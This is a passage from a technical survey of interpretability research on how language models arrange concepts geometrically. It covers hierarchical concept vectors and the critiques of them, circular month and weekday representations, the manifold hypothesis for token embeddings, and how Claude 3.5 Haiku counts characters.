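The parent vector and (child − parent) were also nearly at right angles across the noun hierarchy, as predicted, with a cosine close to 0. Results for LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, were similar.

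They also calculated how adding the vector for a contrast between two parent categories changes the scores. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in the score difference between pairs of words.

| Contrast added | Change between its own words | Contrast further down | Change between its words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
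| Fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well, but individual pairs fit less well. A change of 1.22 in the score difference between a mammal word and a reptile word multiplies or divides the odds between them by 3.4, where the theory predicts no change. The table is also weaker evidence than a steering experiment. The change is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembedding vectors, so it is the same for every text and follows from the unembedding matrix alone. The vectors for this calculation were also estimated from the full word lists, with no words set aside.

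### The same pictures from bleggs and rubes

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on word lists that should not have had this geometry. One list grouped emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness. Another had five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated objects. They also kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones. Each time, they got right angles and simplices that looked like the original ones. They concluded that both results follow from whitening and high dimensionality, and so reveal nothing about what the model has learned.

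Their simplest example has a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a space of six dimensions. With this much room, whitening can make the token vectors perpendicular to one another, each with length 1. (Subtracting the average spoils these right angles a little, but the relations below still hold.) Now suppose that someone invents a hierarchy in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and d, e and f are "rubes". Bleggs come in three kinds: a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". The concept vectors are

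blegg = (a + b + c)/3, rube = (d + e + f)/3, lant = a, nant = b

and they satisfy the first three of the predicted relations:

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

blegg · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

(blegg − rube) · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The average is the right definition because it satisfies the rule for lengths. Its dot product with each blegg token is 1/3, and so is its squared length. Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c, which breaks the rule and gives −2 in the first relation. With the average, their example works. The invented hierarchy has all the right angles, even though the six tokens don't need to mean anything.

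Gemma has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular, but whitening fixes how much they overlap on average, whatever the model has learned. It gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in each of the 2,048 directions, so a token's squared length averages 2,048, and the dot product of two randomly chosen tokens is typically about √2048. Their cosine is therefore typically about √2048/2048, or 0.022, the same as for random directions.

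However, whitening fixes only the average over all 256,000 tokens, which would hardly change if a few hundred animal words all had cosines of 0.2 with one another. Whitening therefore explains why unrelated concepts look perpendicular, but not why an unseen animal word scores close to 1 on the animal vector.

### Points in high dimensions avoid small convex hulls

The polytope result is less informative than the right angles. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. In 2,048 dimensions, any 2,049 points form a simplex unless they all lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions, which randomly chosen points practically never do. So the vectors for four nonsense categories form a tetrahedron, just as the vectors for mammals, birds, fish and reptiles do.

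In high dimensions, a random unrelated point has no chance of landing inside the hull. The hull's four points span only three dimensions, so it has no volume in the full space. In a plane, by contrast, a fourth random point often lands inside the triangle formed by the other three.

Adding more points hardly raises the chance that their hull contains a new one. Suppose every entry of every point is a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1. A new point x then has a squared length of about 2,048, while its dot products with the other points average 0 and have a standard deviation of about 45. If x were in their hull, it would be a weighted average of them, and x · x would be the same weighted average of its dot products with them. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value, so at least one dot product would have to reach about 2,048, which is 45 standard deviations above zero. It would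 take more than 10^400 points to expect one that large.

In the pictures, the words of each category gather near the corners of the simplex. The method itself produced much of this clustering, because Park and colleagues drew their polytopes from vectors fitted to all the words in the picture. A space of 2,048 dimensions has many directions along which a hundred words have nearly the same projection, and the estimation method searches for such directions. Separating cars from bicycles by adding measurements until a boundary appears is the same mistake.

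Real categories may still look different from random groups in these pictures. A repeat of the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary also produced simplices, but they lay closer to the centre than the animals did. We would expect this if animal words share a component, because averaging keeps a shared component at full length, while the average of a hundred perpendicular vectors of equal length is only a tenth as long as each one.

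### The authors' reply

Park and his co-authors agreed that their original experiments had too few baselines, and added several to the published version. They also answered the challenge about emotions, in which joy had appeared perpendicular to sadness. The critics' plot used the plane spanned by the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, and nobody had estimated a vector for joy. When Park's team estimated one from the critics' word lists, joy and sadness had a cosine of 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions. The cosine between sadness and (sadness − joy) was 0.68, whereas the theory would have required 0 if joy had been a child of sadness.

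The critics had expected opposites to point in opposite directions, which would give a negative cosine rather than 0.22. The reply was that joy and sadness are causally separable, since some texts make words for both more likely, so nothing requires a negative cosine. The theory favours a positive one, because both concepts are emotions and should share that component. The critics still worried that subtracting sadness would not steer a model towards joy, but under the theory one would steer with the difference (joy − sadness).

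The first new baseline replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between the parent and (child − parent) was then far from 0. The authors concluded that the original right angles were not just a by-product of high dimensions.

This baseline is weaker than it looks. If the vectors u and v of two unrelated concepts are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between (u − v) and v is −1/√2, or −0.71. Most vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so a random parent gives a value far from 0. The bleggs pass this test too. The cosine is 0 for lant's "true" parent and −0.5 if rube is assumed to be the parent instead.

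The second baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words but kept the word lists. A child category might now contain the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angles remained. In an appendix, Park and colleagues explain this with a calculation that is essentially the blegg example. If the child's words are a subset of the parent's, and all the vectors are roughly perpendicular and equally long, the averages satisfy the relation whatever the words mean. The critics were right that any set of nested lists would have passed the original test.

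To break the nesting, the next test used a separate 70 per cent sample of words for each category, so some words in the child's sample were missing from the parent's. The right angles remained in the real hierarchy but disappeared from the shuffled one.

A calculation shows why the shuffled hierarchy fails. Suppose the parent has 200 words, the child has 100 of them, and all the word vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. With the full lists, the dot product of the two averages is 100/(100 × 200) = 0.005. The squared length of the parent's average is 1/200, also 0.005, so the parent is perpendicular to (child − parent), as the relation requires. The 70 per cent samples have 140 and 70 words, and share about 49. Their averages have a dot product of 49/(70 × 140), which is still 0.005, but the squared length of the parent's average rises to 1/140, or 0.007. The cosine between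 the parent and (child − parent) is then −0.24.

Real animal words share a component, so any large sample of them gives nearly the same average, regardless of which words two samples have in common. The split therefore tests whether a concept vector depends on the particular words used to estimate it, and Gemma's vectors passed. This is the strongest result in the exchange, and the original pictures could not have shown it.

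Part of the remaining agreement follows from arithmetic. If a parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, weighted by category size, then the dot products of the parent with each (child − parent) must average to 0 under the same weights. Each product is small only if the vectors for mammals, birds and fish extend about equally far in the "animal" direction, as the theory predicts.

### The right angles without a language model

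The hierarchy in Gemma's unembedding vectors is therefore real, but the theory's explanation for it may be wrong. Park and colleagues derived the right angles from what a concept vector should do when someone adds it to λ. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives them instead from how often words appear near each other.

They start from the fact that words close together in WordNet tend to occur together in text. They fitted a curve to Wikipedia in which words one step apart in the hierarchy appear together about 1.8 times as often as expected by chance, words two steps apart 1.2 times, and words three steps apart 1.05 times. They then built word vectors from this curve alone and ran the same test as Park and colleagues. Again, the cosines between a parent and (child − parent) gathered near 0, and shuffled parents gave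 clearly different values.

Four words are enough to show how co-occurrence produces a hierarchy. Suppose "dog" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.5, as do "rose" and "tulip", while every animal–flower pair has 0.1 and each word has 1 with itself. The main patterns of variation in this table, in order of strength, are:

| Pattern over dog, cat, rose, tulip | Strength |
|---|---|
| All four alike (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 |
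| Animals against flowers (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 |
| Dog against cat (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Rose against tulip (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Nava and Wyart prove that the broad division comes before the fine ones in any symmetric binary tree where similarity falls with distance. They found the same ordering in Gemma's unembedding vectors, well above a baseline with shuffled labels, and it held with or without whitening. Whitening therefore doesn't create the hierarchy, although the exact right angles depend on it. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the pattern was much weaker but still above the baselines.

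The right angles are not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies, because vectors produced without any mechanism have them too. A language model may still make use of the hierarchy.

The theory's predictions hold less well for concepts that are not single words. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested 201 mathematical concepts, representing each by the model's activations on texts about it. Some were structures such as groups and rings, whose definitions determine which includes which. For these structures, Park and colleagues' estimator did not produce the predicted right angle between a parent and (child − parent). The concept vectors reflected how closely two concepts are related but not which one includes the other, and simple word statistics from the same texts did as well or better. A probe on the model's activations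 could detect whether a given object was an instance of a given structure, so the model had more information than its concept vectors did. Park and colleagues had limited their claims to the final layer and left the geometry of internal layers as an open question, so this result limits the theory's scope more than it contradicts it.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the original work, questions the use of one flat geometry for the whole space. It argues that two vectors λ should count as close if they lead to similar output probabilities, so the same step can count as a different distance in different parts of the space. In an image–text model, the point halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favours pictures of a black-and-white dog, whereas averaging the two sets of probabilities gives a mixture of pictures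 of black dogs and pictures of white dogs. The paper's steering method moves λ along a curve and changes unrelated outputs less than adding a fixed vector does. The right angles followed from the rule that adding ℓ_animal changes nothing else in any context, and that rule now looks more like an idealisation than a description of how these models behave.

### Whether the arrangement of features carries meaning

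Researchers using WordNet tested for a shape they had chosen in advance. Another approach is to start with the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds and look at how they are arranged. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) did this for Gemma-2-2b at three scales.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen, but at first found mostly noise. One cause, in the early layers, was that the largest differences between words reflected their length, so "Switzerland" was far from everything else. Removing such directions with linear discriminant analysis made the parallelograms much clearer. But linear discriminant analysis is related to the method that produced simplices from nonsense categories. It selects directions that separate the labelled groups, so an improvement is most convincing on word pairs that were not used to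 choose the directions.

The evidence at the middle scale is better. Li and colleagues took about 16,000 SAE features from layer 12 and grouped them by how often they were active together within 256-token stretches of text, without using their directions. Features for code and mathematics formed one group and features for ordinary English another. They tested whether the directions alone could recover these groups. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above chance by one measure and 74 by another.

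These figures show that the relation exists, but they don't measure its strength. With thousands of features, even a weak relation can be many standard deviations from chance. The baselines, random labels and random directions, were also easy to beat, since Nava and Wyart's result would already lead us to expect features that occur together to lie near each other. A harder baseline would use directions built only from co-occurrence counts, to test whether the model's features have any structure beyond what co-occurrence explains.

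At the largest scale, the variance of the features along the nth principal component falls roughly as a power of n. The exponent is −0.47 in layer 12 and about −0.25 near the beginning and end of the model. In layer 12, the hundredth component therefore has about 11 per cent of the variance of the first, compared with about 1 per cent in the mouse visual cortex, where variance falls roughly as 1/n. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information, but say they have not explained why any of these structures form.

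Mendel argued in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) that superposition theory leaves a gap here. Under that theory, a complete account of an activation space would consist of a list of the features, when each is active, and the fact that their directions are nearly perpendicular. Mendel imagines using this account to build a copy in which the same features are active on the same texts but point in new random directions. If the account were complete, the copy would be as good as the original. But the copy would lose the circle on which the days of the week lie in order, and related features would no longer appear next to each other in maps of SAE features. Mendel expects it to be less usable for a model. Adding the full list of directions to the account would reproduce the original arrangement without explaining it.

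Mendel sees three possibilities: each shape may need its own explanation, a general theory of arrangement may supplement superposition, or a new theory may replace it. A thought experiment supports the third. Suppose a space arranges sentences by meaning, so that a sentence about blue boats is near other sentences about boats and near others about blue things. An SAE would probably find a "boat" feature and a "blue" feature, because the sentences form those clusters. The clusters would be real, but they would result from the layout of the space rather than being its building blocks.

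Work from 2026 supports the second option, at least for clusters. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues mostly had independent features, for which interference only adds error. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia, where words are strongly correlated. Interference can then help. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value f. If both use the direction 1/√2 in a single dimension, then h is √2 × f, and reading either feature gives √2 × f × 1/√2 = f, which is correct. Half of this comes from the feature itself and half from the other feature's interference. The two directions have a total squared length of 1, whereas storing the features separately at full length would require 2.

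In Prieto and colleagues' network, words with related meanings clustered together when the network had only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when training penalised large weights, as language model training usually does. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this kind of overlap structural, and calls overlap caused by a shortage of dimensions incidental. It points out that a list of independent directions does not distinguish the two.

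Mendel allowed that a list of correlations between features might be enough to determine their arrangement, but doubted that anyone could understand such a list. Prieto and colleagues' results make it more plausible that correlations are enough, since correlations in the text produced clusters. The results don't settle whether a language model's later layers depend on where the features lie. Mendel's claim that the rearranged copy would be less usable is a prediction about behaviour, so measuring which features lie close together can't test it. One way to test it is to turn a ring of weekdays by one day, which should change the model's answer by one day.

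## Months and weekdays arranged in circles

Mistral 7B, a small open model, represents the seven weekdays as points arranged in a ring in calendar order. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) moved activations from one place on such rings to another, which changed models' answers to questions about dates. The circle has since become the standard example of a feature that is not a single direction. Later work has explained why such circles form and found that at least one model does calendar arithmetic without them.

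### Features that cannot be split

A two-dimensional picture does not prove that a feature has two dimensions, because two unrelated one-dimensional features also fill a plane. Engels and colleagues therefore define when a feature is *irreducible*. They consider every rotation and shift of the feature's coordinates, and ask whether the coordinates ever fall into two groups that meet one of these conditions:

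- The groups are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- The groups are never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction and a text mentions only one breed.

A feature is irreducible if it meets neither condition under any rotation or shift. On a circle of radius 1, for example, if the first coordinate is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two are not independent. Rotating the circle doesn't change this. The circle also can't be split into simpler pieces, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

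Real activations rarely fit such a definition exactly. Even if the weekdays sat at the corners of a perfect heptagon, a line through two corners would contain two-sevenths of the points. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how reducible a feature is, using two indices. The first is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. The second is the largest share of points that lie inside a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

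To search for such features, the researchers used the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Two directions would be enough to describe a circle's plane, but most points would then need both to be active. The sparsity penalty favours many directions spread around the circle, with only a few active for each point ("What sparse autoencoders recover from curved structure"). Because neighbouring directions are similar, the researchers grouped the directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components.

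In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years formed rings in the right order. Out of 1,000 groups, they ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two indices. The rings usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first reflected how strongly the feature was active.

The calendar order of the months and weekdays around their circles is good evidence against coincidence. Seven items can be arranged around a ring in 360 different orders, and twelve in about 20 million, if we ignore the starting point and direction. Even after choosing the clearest of a few planes, the probability of the months falling in order by chance would be very small.

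### Moving a day around the circle

The interventions used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". There were 49 weekday problems and 144 month problems.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would get about 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems right, and GPT-2 did about as well, so it represents weekdays and months in circles but cannot do the arithmetic. The two larger models did much better on the calendar problems than on the same sums written as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face.

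Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map the top five principal components of the activation at the day or month token onto a circle. They then set the activation to another day's position on that circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this moved the model's answer towards the correct answer for the new day almost as well as replacing the whole activation did. This method usually worked better than replacing all five components with those from another prompt.

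A probe fitted to only seven weekday averages is weak evidence by itself. The averages span six dimensions once their mean is subtracted, so a probe with access to five of those dimensions could explain about 83 per cent of a circle with the days in random order. The plane that the autoencoder found without any information about circles is therefore a useful check. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, interventions in that plane shifted the score difference between the old and new answers to −2.01, nearly as far as the fitted probe's −2.58. When both layer-8 probes were used at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted probe had almost no effect.

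These results show that the plane carries enough information for the model to identify the day in the question, but they don't show that the model uses the circular order. Swapping Monday's point for Thursday's would work just as well if the seven points were scrambled within the plane, provided later layers could distinguish them.

### Why text statistics produce circles

The order itself can come from the training text. Nava and Wyart explained the right angles in word hierarchies by how often words appear together, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, a group that includes both of them, explain the circles in a similar way. They measure the association between words i and j as

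M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

Here P_ij is the probability that the two words appear near each other, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. A pair that appears together twice as often as expected has an association of 1/1.5, or 0.67. Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn vectors that approximately reproduce the strongest patterns in the table of these associations.

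In Wikipedia, the association between two months depends almost entirely on the time between them. January and March are about as strongly associated as June and August. If only the time between months mattered, each row in a twelve-by-twelve table of these associations would be the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a table *circulant*.

Take the pattern that gives month j the value cos(2πnj/12), a wave with n cycles per year. Multiplying the row for month i by this pattern pairs the month d places later with the one d places earlier. Since cos(A + B) + cos(A − B) = 2 cos A cos B, the result is

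λ_n × cos(2πni/12)

where

λ_n = c₀ + 2c₁ cos(πn/6) + 2c₂ cos(2πn/6) + … + 2c₅ cos(5πn/6) + c₆ cos(πn)

Multiplying the wave by the table therefore gives the same wave scaled by λ_n, so the wave is an eigenvector of the table. The same calculation works for sines. The first two coordinates of month j's embedding are then √λ₁ cos(2πj/12) and √λ₁ sin(2πj/12), which trace a circle over the year. The next pair has two cycles per year, and so on.

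The size of each wave depends on how quickly the association fades. Karkada and colleagues find that it falls off roughly as e^(−distance/σ), with contributions from the previous and following years added in. They give the year a length of 2, so σ = 1 means half a year. For months 0 to 6 apart, the formula then gives 1.31, 1.16, 1.05, 0.96, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.85. Putting these values into λ_n and dividing by 6, to match the paper's scaling, gives the squared amplitudes:

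| Cycles per year | Twelve months | Limit for very many dates | Share of variance, twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 9% |

The limit follows from the formula 2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²). The first two components form a circle, but the third has about 54 per cent of the circle's amplitude and rises and falls twice a year. This bends the loop in three dimensions, like the edge of a Pringles crisp, and a flat circle would miss about 39 per cent of the variance. Sequences that do not wrap around, such as the years from 1700 to 2020, form open curves with similar ripples. These ripples also appear when a model counts characters ("How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters along a curve").

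The predicted curves match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B. The exponential formula fits badly only for a month's association with itself. Correcting that would add the same amount to every λ_n, which would change the shares in the table but not the order of the waves.

### Removing the months from each other's company

If the circle depended only on how often months appear together, removing those statistics should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur. In practice, they set the 144 month–month entries of the table to zero, the value for unrelated words, and left the text alone. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out May when computing the principal components, because its use as a verb distorts its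 vector.)

The order survives because many other words carry information about the season. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. The embeddings have 1,000 dimensions, too few to reproduce every entry in the full table of 25,000 words, so they keep the strongest patterns, including the seasonal one. Changing 144 entries hardly affects a pattern that so many words share. Even a table with only the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but it was not enough when the words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

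*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries. The waves appear because shifting every month by the same amount leaves the associations between months unchanged. Other sets of words can have other symmetries, and each symmetry has its own family of waves.

Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving all the chords up by the same interval, or turning them upside down so that major and minor swap, leaves their associations roughly unchanged. These symmetries account for 82 per cent of the variation in the chord table. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords, and the predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the learned embeddings. For stars and other celestial objects, the corresponding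 waves are spherical harmonics, the patterns in which a sphere can vibrate. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined.

Such agreement needs a baseline because the researchers rotate the predictions to line up with the data before comparing them. For the months, their baseline was shuffled labels, which gave an average cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.96 for the correct labels.

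### Arithmetic without the calendar circle

If text statistics alone can produce a circle, its presence is weak evidence about what a model computes. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than using a circle to compute the answer. It had been natural to suppose that language models would use circles for this, because small networks trained only on modular addition do.

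They first searched for small subspaces in which copying activations from one prompt to another changed the answer as predicted. This located the addition in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the question. Using probes, they found the month circle at the starting month's token in every part of the network they tested. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined the two inputs.

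Copying activations between tasks gave more direct evidence. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Two month questions with the same answer, March, but with sums of 3 and 15, produced different numbers when copied into addition problems, whereas a calendar circle would have put both sums at the same point. The model also computed the right sum in many problems it got wrong. For "twenty months after October", it could compute 30 and then fail to convert it to June.

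The addition does use circles, but their periods are numbers such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 12 or 7. The circle with period 10 puts 4 and 14 at the same point, and the one with period 20 puts them on opposite sides. About 0.2 per cent of the neurons in the MLP layer, 28 in all, write to these circles. Setting those 28 to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the others to zero cut it only to 86 per cent.

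This is compatible with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the starting month before the model did the addition, so the circle could represent the starting month, August, without being used to add six. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not work out how the model converts 14 to February. Mistral 7B may do the arithmetic differently. But in Llama-3.1-8B, looking at the month circle would have suggested the wrong algorithm.

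### The gaps between the days

Describing the seven weekdays as a ring also suggests that the positions between them have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where adding "very early" to a weekday moved its activation towards the previous day and adding "very late" moved it towards the next. The ring might then represent time continuously, with Monday evening between Monday and Tuesday.

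Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that reading, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They reproduced the shifts but found that a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Most of the variation with clock time lay outside the weekday plane.

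They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday's activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the time-of-day direction, which lies outside the plane, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier one way and 1.1 hours later the other. The ring therefore seems to have almost no role in representing the hour.

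Prompts that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not fill the gaps either. As the prompts became less definite, activations moved towards the centre but stayed near the line for one of the two days. In ordinary web text, the activations for each weekday were widely scattered and did reach into the gaps, but most of this scatter came from the context, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, seven separate clusters remained.

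When researchers moved an activation steadily around the ring at layer 2, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. The changes were smoother at layer 28, as an earlier study had found, but that layer is so close to the output that little computation remains to turn a gradual change into a step. These steps are weaker evidence than the clock-time test, because the researchers chose the curve that joins the days and the scores for the weekday names account for part of the effect. Weekdays are also discrete in language, whereas a concept such as colour could well have a meaningful continuum.

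### Comparing rival shapes

Seven clusters in a ring can look the same as a continuous circle in a plot. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, supervised multi-dimensional scaling, that scores each proposed shape instead of relying on judgement by eye.

The researcher first gives every input a label, such as its date as a fraction of the year, and works out how far apart any two labels would be on each shape. On a line, 1 January and 31 December are about 1 apart, the greatest possible distance. On a circle of radius 1, they almost touch, while dates half a year apart are 2 apart. For separate clusters, the distance is 0 within a category and 1 between any two categories.

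For each shape, the method finds the linear projection W, usually into three dimensions, that makes the distances between projected activations match the ideal ones as closely as possible. It then scores the shape on activations that it did not use for fitting:

stress = the sum of (projected distance − ideal distance)² over all pairs / the sum of (ideal distance)² over all pairs

A lower stress means a better fit. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes, including lines, semicircles, circles and clusters. When three small language models had to compare people's birthdays, a circle fitted the activations for the dates best. When the models had to identify who was born in a particular season, clusters fitted best, although the dates covered the same range. The shape therefore depends partly on the task, and the description "the months form a circle" is incomplete unless it includes the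 prompt and the token position.

The stress scores of different shapes are often close, so the researchers repeated the fits on many divisions of the data and tested whether the best shape's lead was statistically significant. Even when the lead is clear, that shape is only the best of those tested. The limit of three dimensions also puts some shapes at a disadvantage, because at most four clusters can all be equally far apart in three dimensions, but Tiblias and colleagues report similar results with more dimensions.

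They also added noise to the subspaces the method had found, and the models' answers got worse. Equal noise in random subspaces had little effect. This shows that the models use information in the subspaces the method found, but not that they use the shape the dates form there, since noise would also make the answers worse if the dates were in scrambled order.

### Testing for any smooth surface

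Lines and circles are manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces. Many methods assume that a network's representations lie near some manifold, without specifying which. This is called the manifold hypothesis. Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested it on the token embeddings of four models in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025).

The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the embeddings around a given token lie on a smooth surface without sharp bends. On a surface of dimension d, the number of tokens within a distance r of that token should grow roughly as r^d. Doubling the distance should give roughly four times as many neighbours in two dimensions and eight times as many in three. A graph of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r should then be roughly a straight line with slope d. A significant change in the slope is evidence against a smooth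 surface.

A second null hypothesis, the *fiber bundle* hypothesis, allows for a surface with some thickness. A sheet of paper looks three-dimensional from very close and two-dimensional from further away, so the slope may fall as r grows. It may never rise. Robinson and colleagues tested for a rise separately at small and larger distances, with these results:

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Reject a manifold | Reject a fiber bundle, small distances | Reject a fiber bundle, larger distances |
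|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The tests therefore reject the manifold hypothesis for all four models, and the fiber bundle hypothesis for all but Pythia6.9B. Many of the tokens that lead to these rejections are word fragments or can appear only at the beginning of a word.

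The rejections involve only about one token in a thousand. They are enough to refute the claim that the whole vocabulary lies on one smooth surface, but the test cannot confirm that the other tokens do. The estimated dimensions are also evidence against a single manifold, which would have the same dimension everywhere. At small distances in GPT2, the estimate is 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter.

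A rejection can mean a real corner or pinch, or only a surface that bends more sharply than the test allows. The researchers chose that limit by inspecting graphs for a sample of tokens, so the exact counts depend partly on their judgement. They expect prompts containing the irregular tokens to produce less stable answers, but left measuring this to later experiments.

These rejections don't rule out the month circle. The test examines each token's neighbourhood among the stored embeddings of the whole vocabulary, before any layer has processed them. The twelve months can lie on a loop in a few dimensions of that space even if the vocabulary around them forms no smooth surface.

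## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters along a curve

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a new line starts whenever the next word would not fit. A language model that predicts such text also has to predict the line breaks, but the tokens it receives are not labelled with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The work on months left it unclear how far models compute with the circles that researchers find in their activations. Gurnee and colleagues traced the curve that represents character counts from the attention heads that build it to the decision to break the line, which depends on it.

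### A linear probe that works on a curve

In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits. To get both cases right, the model needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width, and the length of a word not yet written. It can only infer the line width from earlier lines.

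For a larger dataset, the researchers removed all line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at the last word boundary within a fixed width. The widths ran from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 explained 98.5 per cent of the variance in the character count (R² = 0.985). This looks like a clear example of the linear representation hypothesis, with the model representing the count as a single direction whose strength grows with each character.

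Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 residual stream over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 mean vectors. Plotted along their first three principal components, these vectors form a twisting curve that resembles a helix. It takes six components to capture 95 per cent of their variance, whereas one would capture all of it if the vectors lay on a straight line.

A perfect helix shows how both results can be true. Suppose that the vector for count c is (cos c, sin c, c). A linear probe that reads only the third coordinate recovers c with an R² of 1, even though the points lie on a curve. Such a probe works whenever the curve rises at a constant rate along one direction, whatever it does in the others. A high R² therefore shows that a linear probe can recover the count, but not that the model stores the count as a multiple of one vector.

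Also, if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about 5 characters, which is too large to reliably detect that "aluminum" misses the limit by one. The model's estimate becomes more precise over the next few layers.

### Ten features on one curve

The researchers first found the count with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several layers. Ten of its 10 million features tracked the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the counts get larger. The features resemble an animal's place cells.

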